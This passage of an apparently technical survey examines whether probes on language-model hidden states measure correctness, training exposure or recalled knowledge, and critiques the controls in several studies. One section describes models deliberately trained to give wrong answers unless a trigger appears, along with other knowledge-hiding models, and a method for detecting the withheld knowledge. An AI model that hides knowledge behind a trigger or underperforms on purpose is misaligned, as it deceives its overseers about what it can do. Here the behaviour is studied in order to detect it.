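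Several studies have trained probes to predict correctness from hidden states partway through the reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave 750 easy and 750 hard competition mathematics problems to two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each of ten points between 4 and 512 tokens into the reasoning, David trained a new linear probe on the pooled final-layer hidden states of the last four tokens. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. The best baseline, which used the length of the text and the entropy of the next-token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.59 at eight tokens.

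Much of that early signal could reflect problem difficulty. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems alone and 0.72 on hard ones, so it had learned more than the easy/hard split, but less than its overall AUROC suggests.

The labels may also be unreliable, because David stopped generation at 512 tokens. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) report in *What Am I Missing?* that three Qwen3 models averaged about 4,600 to 6,900 tokens on similar problems with reasoning on. Some of the answers labeled wrong in David's data may have been unfinished, in which case the probe was partly predicting length.

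The overall AUROC declined later in the reasoning. David attributes this to a change in the sample, which shrank from 1,500 responses at 4 tokens to 566 at 512 tokens as the model finished the easier problems. Within each difficulty group, accuracy stayed nearly constant. A study of how scores change therefore has to follow the same responses throughout, or the average may change only because some responses have ended.

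Measuring how the probe score changes during a response requires a score from before the reasoning starts. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, found that a probe could predict well whether a chain of thought would succeed, even before the model generated a token. A high score four tokens into the response may therefore be little higher than the score at the end of the prompt.

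### The looped-model study

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* has stricter controls for text and difficulty. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions supplied facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown, so they tested logic rather than recall from the weights.

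Earlier versions of the study had probed all the text before the line that gives the final answer. When Kirin checked one set of responses, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been reading the answer. The November 2026 version uses only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only responses that have not stated an answer by that point. On the first set of questions, the AUROCs for predicting correctness were:

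| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Classifier based on words and character sequences | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and depth of the proof | 0.686 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text | 0.770 |

The probe far outperformed token probabilities, but two facts about the question account for much of its lead, and DeBERTa, a strong text model, did as well as the probe. When Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe reached 0.777, but this comparison included only 29 wrong answers.

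In a second set of questions, the probe scored the right response higher than a wrong response to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than how difficult the question was. The word-based classifier scored the right response higher in 75%.

The timing of the answers suggests that both were mainly detecting when the model gave a wrong answer early. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong response usually stated its answer earlier than the right one. The probe favoured the right response in 76% of the pairs where this happened and 52% of the rest. On grade-school mathematics problems, the same-question result was 53%, too close to chance to settle whether there was any signal.

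Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether writing changes the signal. They paused a model partway through a mathematics problem and had it write a question for a "teacher", which was usually the same model. They then trained a probe on the final-layer hidden states from before and after the question to predict how often the model would eventually be right. The two states together predicted this better than either alone. The teacher had not yet replied, so writing the question had changed the hidden states in an informative way without any outside information.

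The change did not help the model much. When the researchers used the probe to decide when to ask the teacher, asking was as likely to turn a correct solution into a wrong one as to fix a wrong one.

### What a rising score could mean

AUROC can rise while the average score stays level, because AUROC depends only on how the responses rank. If the score of one response rises between its tenth and hundredth tokens, the model may have recalled more relevant knowledge, done more computation with the knowledge it already had, or settled on an answer. Alternatively, the text may now reveal the answer.

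Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to find out when an answer is settled. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Redux, which relies mainly on recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science problems. They compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice from the start of its reasoning:

- **An attention probe** takes a learned weighted average of the hidden states so far. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.
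- **Forced answering** cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose.
- **A text monitor**, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads the reasoning and reports which answer it indicates, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the beginning, well before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping once the probe was confident saved 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

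On recall questions, the model could often give its final answer before writing most of its reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor probably overstates this, because the probe always had to pick an option while the monitor could decline to answer. This difference doesn't affect the forced answers.

A probe that predicts a model's final choice may be detecting the correct answer rather than the model's commitment to its choice. The two are hard to tell apart when the model is usually right. Kirin trained a probe to predict which of three options a response would end with, then applied it to 155 responses that ended with a wrong one. The probe had learned to identify the correct option instead, picking it 69.7% of the time and the model's own choice only 17.4% of the time.

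Text can still help a model answer after explicit statements of the answer are removed. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, inserted finished reasoning into a model's context and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They call the answering model the "probe", but they trained no classifier for this test. In one configuration on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled and 69.6% when all the words were shuffled.

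In further tests, deleting sentences that stated the answer made almost no difference. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. The useful information was therefore spread through the text, in the particular words the reasoning model had chosen. A probe applied to that text could score higher because of those words, even if the model under study had recalled nothing more itself.

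In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, a probe for the final answer improved gradually with layer depth when the model answered directly. Once the reasoning was in the context, the probe was accurate at every depth. High accuracy in the earliest layers suggests that the written reasoning already contains most of the information needed to determine the answer.

No single control separates all four explanations, but an experiment exists for each pair:

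| Explanations to separate | Experiment |
|---|---|
| More recall or more computation | Recalled facts against filler of the same length (Gekhman and colleagues) |
| More recall or a settled answer | Whether the probe picks the correct option when the model is about to choose another (Kirin) |
| More recall or revealing text | A text classifier trained on the same tokens, before any stated answer (Kirin) |
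| More computation or a settled answer | Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer (Boppana and colleagues) |
| More computation or revealing text | Filler, which contains no clues (Gekhman and colleagues) |
| A settled answer or revealing text | A probe against a monitor that reads only the text (Boppana and colleagues) |

Some of these comparisons are harder to interpret than others. A text classifier like DeBERTa can do as well as a probe because the model has written out what it recalled, so the classifier's success doesn't rule out recall. If a probe can read an answer option before the model gives a wrong answer, that option may reflect computation as well as recall, as it must have in Kirin's logic task.

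The design of *Thinking to Recall* could be used for a direct test on factual questions. A researcher could supply the same correct and incorrect answers after no reasoning, after filler and after the filtered list of recalled facts, and probe the exact answer tokens each time. If the facts widened the gap in probe score between correct and incorrect answers more than filler did, and more than a text classifier could explain, that would be good evidence of newly activated knowledge.

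## Tests that change the knowledge or the activations

Most of the experiments so far compared a probe's score with a label without changing the model. Researchers can also control which facts a model has learned and check whether the score changes accordingly, as Gottesman and Geva did when they fine-tuned a model on one entity at a time. Or they can alter hidden states and check whether the answer changes, which tests whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

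### A record of what the model was shown

Researchers usually can't tell whether a model's training data included a given fact from Wikipedia. Artem Suslov avoided this problem in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (November 2026) by inventing 2,000 people, each with a birth year, a city, a street address, a move-in year and a housemate. Suslov fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on about 156,000 questions and answers covering half of these people. After five passes, the model answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly.

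Two small neural networks then took the model's final-layer hidden states as input. The first used the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the question concerned people the model had been shown, people it had not, or both. The second also used the hidden state at the last token of the response, and labelled the response "reliable", "questionable" or "no training evidence".

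These response labels are almost the same as the exposure labels, although their names suggest correctness. Regardless of content, every response about unshown people was labelled "no training evidence" and every response to a mixed question "questionable". A response about shown people was labelled "reliable" if it matched the reference, and 798 of the 800 in the test set did. Both networks were therefore predicting exposure almost entirely, so comparing them gives an idea of what the response adds. The table shows their accuracy alongside that of a classifier given only the words.

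| Test questions | Words of question and response | Question state | Question and response states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 54.7% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| Open recall ("In what year was Ada Dalewood born?") | 50.7% | 46.8% | 63.2% |
| Yes or no ("Is this correct? Ada Dalewood was born in 1961.") | 56.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |

The response state helped a lot on open questions and hardly at all on yes-or-no ones. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no question already contains a candidate fact, so before writing anything, the model can compare that fact with what it has learned. In an open question, the candidate fact first appears in the response. This fits the earlier finding that probes work best at the exact answer tokens. Small differences mean little, though, because every run used the same random seed, and for each figure Suslov picked the checkpoint that did best on the test questions from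 runs with different learning rates.

A probe could also predict exposure correctly without the model recalling a fact. The model saw every attribute of a shown person and none of an unshown one, so recognising the name "Ada Dalewood" would be enough. Ferrando and colleagues found directions that track this kind of recognition for real entities. Withholding one attribute of each shown person and asking about it would separate the two explanations, because the model would have seen the name but not the requested fact.

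### LUMOS and the averaged score

*LUMOS* (October 2026) applies the same idea to the original training data of three OLMo 2 models, whose whole training corpus is public. The "seen" questions come from web pages and academic papers in that corpus, and the "unseen" ones concern events after 25 March 2025. Its knowledge-retention score is a probe's average output on correct answers supplied to the model.

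Some unseen questions might be answerable from older knowledge. To remove them, the researchers asked each of the three models each question 11 times in open form and dropped the question if any of the 33 answers was right. The table gives the averaged scores, as percentages, with and without this filter.

| Questions | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, web | 83 | 83 | 78 |
| Seen, academic | 80 | 76 | 71 |
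| Unseen, news quiz, filtered | 61 | 51 | 51 |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 64 | 60 | 51 |
| Unseen, news quiz, unfiltered | 42 | 56 | 51 |
| Unseen, current events, unfiltered | 81 | 83 | 83 |

With the filter, the score rises with exposure in training and falls to around 50 to 64 on facts the models could not have learned. Without the filter, correct answers about current events score about as high as those the models saw in training. The models chose the right option for 48–61% of these unfiltered questions, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. Either older knowledge helped the models, or the right option was easy to spot.

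The filter removes both kinds of question, but the researchers applied it only to the unseen set. So the main comparison is between unfiltered seen questions and unseen questions selected because the models failed them. Applying the same filter to both sets would show how much of the gap comes from exposure.

LUMOS also compares frequent entities with entities that appear exactly once in the corpus. The 7B model answered 87% of questions about the frequent ones and 54% about the rare ones, but the averaged scores were 82 and 84. The researchers conclude that the model had encoded the rare facts but failed to express them.

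The averaged score can't adequately support that conclusion because it includes no wrong answers for comparison. The SAPLMA classifier, which picks the right option out of four, was correct on 91% of the frequent questions and 76% of the rare ones, so the hidden states carried less information about rare facts than the averaged score suggests. The classifier still did much better on rare questions than the model itself, which got 54%, though the gap was smaller in the 32B model (79% against 68%). These results support a weaker version of the claim. Part of the gap may come from how LUMOS measured accuracy. Ten of the 11 responses to each question were randomly sampled, which lowers a model's average accuracy, while the classifier always chose the option it scored highest.

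### Removing knowledge

The reverse experiment is to remove knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) compared models that had lost an answer with models that only withheld it. Both give wrong answers, so they can't be told apart by their output alone.

The method reads the model's hidden state at the last token of each option in a multiple-choice question. These are prompt tokens, although each option works much like a supplied answer. Dingeto took questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, subtracted the average state of the wrong options from the state of the right one, and averaged these differences across questions to get a single "recognition direction". On a new question, the method treats the option that scores highest along this direction as the one the model recognises.

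When Gemma 2 9B was trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared, the right option still ranked first 85% of the time, compared with 30% for questions it didn't know. In two knowledge-hiding models built by other researchers, the figures were 93% and 90%. By contrast, after Dingeto applied RMU, an unlearning method that removes knowledge of a subject by misdirecting the model's internal representations of it, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, compared with 35% for unknown questions.

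This is good evidence that the score depends on something other than what the model outputs, but weaker evidence that a low score means the knowledge has gone from the weights. RMU disturbs hidden states, so it may disable a probe that reads them without removing the facts. Other researchers have shown that light fine-tuning can restore much of what unlearning removed. Another method, NPO, which trains the model to treat the answers it should forget as dispreferred, had nearly the same effect on Qwen2.5-7B. When Dingeto applied unlearning only to cybersecurity, recognition also fell in other subjects, from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

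### Decodable information that the model may not use

All these tests concern whether the score follows knowledge, but they don't establish that the knowledge affected the answer. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2022 review by Yonatan Belinkov, points out that information a probe can decode from a hidden state may play no part in the model's output. A probe is trained to find whatever predicts its label, and this training doesn't test what the later layers do with that information.

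To find out, researchers have to change the information and let the remaining layers run. They also need a control, because any large enough change to a hidden state can damage an answer.

The experiment by Wei and colleagues on countries and continents is the clearest case of information that is readable long before it matters. They altered the state of the last prompt token along the direction r that distinguishes two countries' questions. Besides reversing the state's position along r, they tried deleting it. If r has length 1 and the state has the coordinate α along it, measured from the midpoint between the two questions, the changes are:

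deletion: h − αr

reversal: h − 2αr

If Kenya's state is at +3 and China's is at −3, deletion moves Kenya's state to 0 and reversal moves it to −3, China's original position. An effect counted only if it exceeded the worst damage from eight random changes of the same length.

In Qwen-2.5-3B, the direction identified the right country in all 96 test questions at each of the 36 layers. Changing it clearly affected the answer only from layer 28 onwards.

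Even at layer 32, where the effect was largest, deletion never changed the model's choice of continent, though it lowered the preference for the right one. Reversal changed 15 of the 96 choices, and replacing the whole state with the other country's changed all 96. Reversal also moved the continent information at the last layer towards the wrong continent, while the effect of deletion there was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment shows that pushing along the direction can change the model's choice, but not that the model needs the direction to form the fact.

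The distinction between what can steer a model's output and what the model needs to produce it applies to most work of this kind. An intervention can create a hidden state that the model would never produce by itself, and the later layers may respond to that state even if they normally rely on something else.

Wei and colleagues also tried to separate answer content from the directions that select it. Their prompts named two countries and asked about the first or the second. In three models, the answer depended less on the "first or second" direction in later layers but still depended on the continent content. They then fitted a selection direction on prompts that supplied both answers as nonsense words, and deleted it on continent questions, where the model has to supply the answers. Deleting it had a stable effect in only one of nine combinations of model and answer format, and that effect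 was small. A direction that selects among answers in the prompt may therefore not show how a model selects among facts in its weights.

### Copying a state from one question to another

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a state saved from another. It needs no fitted direction, so researchers don't have to check that they fitted the right one, but it copies everything the saved state contains.

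Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, used patching to check a measure of stability. They put 4,411 facts and mathematics problems to 16 models in the original wording and then in paraphrases, other formats, other contexts and other languages, and read the last prompt token each time. Their stability score compares how far an item's hidden state drifts with the typical distance between different items of the same type:

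stability = 1 / (1 + drift)

If rewording a question moves its hidden state as far as the typical distance to another question's state, the drift is 1 and the stability is 0.5. The published score uses the median drift across the kinds of rewording and is averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, those with high stability scores stayed correct 83.8% of the time under a kind of rewording not used to compute the scores, compared with 66.3% for those with low scores. The model can therefore answer two questions correctly the first time but differ in how reliably it answers each one.

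In the patching test, the researchers took the state from the original question and put it into the reworded one. The control used a state from a different question about the same relation, such as another person's birthplace.

| Depth in the network | Right answer with the same item's state | Right answer with another item's state |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 38% | 36% |
| 50–75% | 64% | 34% |
| Last quarter | 87% | 7% |

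At medium depth, it made almost no difference whose state the model received, presumably because later layers could still collect the subject's information from earlier tokens. In the last quarter of the layers, the state determined the answer. The model uses the last prompt token's state in the final layers to produce the first word of the answer, so copying that state may copy a nearly finished choice. The test confirms that these states affect the output, but it can't show that they hold knowledge the model has yet to use in choosing its answer.

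### From reasoning tokens to a direct answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) comes closer to the response-token probe, since the states moved in its experiment came from generated tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions from 25 tasks, then copied the state of each reasoning token, one at a time, into the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

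The probes here are trained to predict the effect a state has when moved, whereas most studies train them to predict whether the text is correct. Linear probes predicted this effect on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. States early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only about 0.55 and 0.53.

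They next built a direction for each question: the average of its recovering states minus half the average of its failed states. Before the model wrote anything, they turned the last prompt state to point along this direction without changing the state's length.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, turned to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
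| Direct answer, turned to the average of its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, turned to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The jump to 85% doesn't prove that the model already knew the answers, because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the states. Llama's reasoning supplied about 185 states per question, and most of the tasks offer only a few possible answers, so some states would give the right one by luck. The direction points toward the states that gave the right answer and the control points toward those that didn't, so a large gap between their results is almost inevitable. A fairer control would sort the states by whether they produced one particular wrong answer. If directions built that way led to that wrong answer just as often, the method would be showing how easily the model can be steered.

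Luck can't explain the arithmetic results. On grade-school math problems, Llama's accuracy was 9% when it answered directly and 85% when it reasoned in writing. With the direction, it wrote out short calculations and was about as accurate as with written reasoning, so the direction seems to have started the computation as well as carried its result. However, these tasks mostly test reasoning over facts in the prompt. And when the researchers trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of direct answers, so the method still works only on questions whose answers are already known.

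### Pushing towards a wrong option

Dingeto tested the recognition direction by adding it to the hidden states at the tokens of a wrong option. If the direction only reflected recognition, adding it shouldn't change the model's choice. Gemma 2 9B chose the altered option in 18.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. Adding larger amounts had larger effects. Phi-4 chose the altered option in 12.2% of cases.

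In a second, more important control, adding the direction that raises the output score of the option's letter at the same tokens never changed the choice. The recognition direction is also almost at right angles to that output direction, so it doesn't work just by promoting a letter. It seems to affect an earlier step, in which the model compares the options. But adding the recognition direction failed to change the choice four times out of five, and removing it did not clearly impair the model's answers. Here too, the evidence supports the claim that the direction influences the choice, but not that the model needs it.

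All four of these studies altered prompt tokens. The same test is harder for a probe on the exact answer tokens, because the model has already generated "Hartford" by the time it computes the state there. Altering that state can only affect what comes next, such as whether the model corrects itself or calls the answer true when asked. To change the answer, a researcher has to alter the state at the token before it. Simhi and colleagues corrected some errors on known facts by shifting the output of attention heads. A full test of a response-token probe would shift the state along the probe's own direction at both the answer token and the token before it.

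### Comparing prompts, personas and languages

If a probe did measure activated knowledge, researchers could use it to test which of two prompts activates more of a model's knowledge. They would ask the same questions under both prompts and compare the average probe scores. The prompts could set different personas, such as an expert historian and a hurried student, or be in different languages.

A prompt also changes the response, and those changes could themselves change the score. The historian might write "Oasis, the Manchester band fronted by Liam Gallagher, played there in 1991", and the student "oasis i think". The first is longer, more formal and contains more facts, and the second contains a hedge. An average over tokens depends on length, a probe can learn that hedges go with errors, and later tokens can draw on facts stated in earlier ones.

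Hidden states also shift for reasons unrelated to any particular fact. Shi and colleagues fitted one common transformation (a rotation, a change of scale and a shift) for each kind of rewording, and it accounted for 93–96% of the squared distance that the hidden states moved. The remainder was specific to individual items and slightly improved predictions of which answers would change. They measured hidden states at the last prompt token, but a similar shift at response tokens could raise or lower all probe scores together.

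Good transfer between prompts doesn't rule this out. Simhi and colleagues' probes worked almost as well under prompts they had not been trained on, which shows only that they still separated right from wrong answers. A probe can separate answers equally well under two prompts even if its average score differs greatly between them, just as changing the bias in the first toy example didn't change the AUROC.

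### Supplying identical text

One control is to feed the same response through the model under both prompts. Every token of the response is then the same, so length, style and content can't explain a difference in score. Crossing both prompts with both responses separates the two effects. The scores here are invented:

| | Historian's response | Student's response |
|---|---|---|
| **After the historian prompt** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
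| **After the student prompt** | 0.74 | 0.55 |

If each prompt keeps its own response, the difference is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. It falls to 0.06 when both prompts are followed by the historian's response and to 0.05 when both are followed by the student's, so about four-fifths of the apparent advantage came from the text of the responses.

The remaining 0.05 or 0.06 could still be a general shift. Supplying wrong answers as well as right ones helps to detect such a shift. Suppose w·h + b averages 2 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones after one prompt, and 3.5 and 0.5 after the other. The gap is 3 both times, so the second prompt has raised both averages by 1.5 without making right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. The comparison has to use w·h + b, because the sigmoid would turn these equal gaps into 0.61 and 0.35. A uniform shift would also leave K, the share of right–wrong pairs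 in the correct order, unchanged.

LUMOS scored the same correct answers with and without five worked examples in the prompt. For frequent entities in the 32B model, the examples raised the averaged score from 72 to 87, while the model's accuracy stayed at 92%. For rare entities, the score hardly changed. The examples may have activated much more knowledge about frequent entities without improving the answers, but it is at least as likely that the scale of the score changed, especially since LUMOS seems to have trained a new probe for each prompt.

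Using identical text removes part of what the researcher may want to measure. A prompt can help a model recall a fact by getting it to write related facts first, like the lists of recalled facts that helped in *Thinking to Recall*. Fixing the text prevents this and leaves only the prompt's effect on how the model processes an answer it didn't choose. A prompt that greatly improves recall could therefore show no effect. The model might also almost never write the supplied text under one of the prompts, and this mismatch may affect the score.

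The crossed design lets the researcher examine both effects, provided that the text effect is treated as a mixture of style, length and possibly knowledge that the prompt brought out. Scoring only the exact answer tokens reduces the part due to length, and a text classifier trained on the same responses roughly indicates how much wording alone can explain.

Languages are harder to compare, because a translated response has different tokens. The control still works when the answer is a name spelled the same way in both languages. A researcher can supply "Oasis", "Blur" and "The Smiths" after the Boardwalk question in English and in French, then compare the score gaps between the right and wrong names across the two languages. If the answer has to be translated, a difference in score could come from the language of the answer or from what the model recalled.
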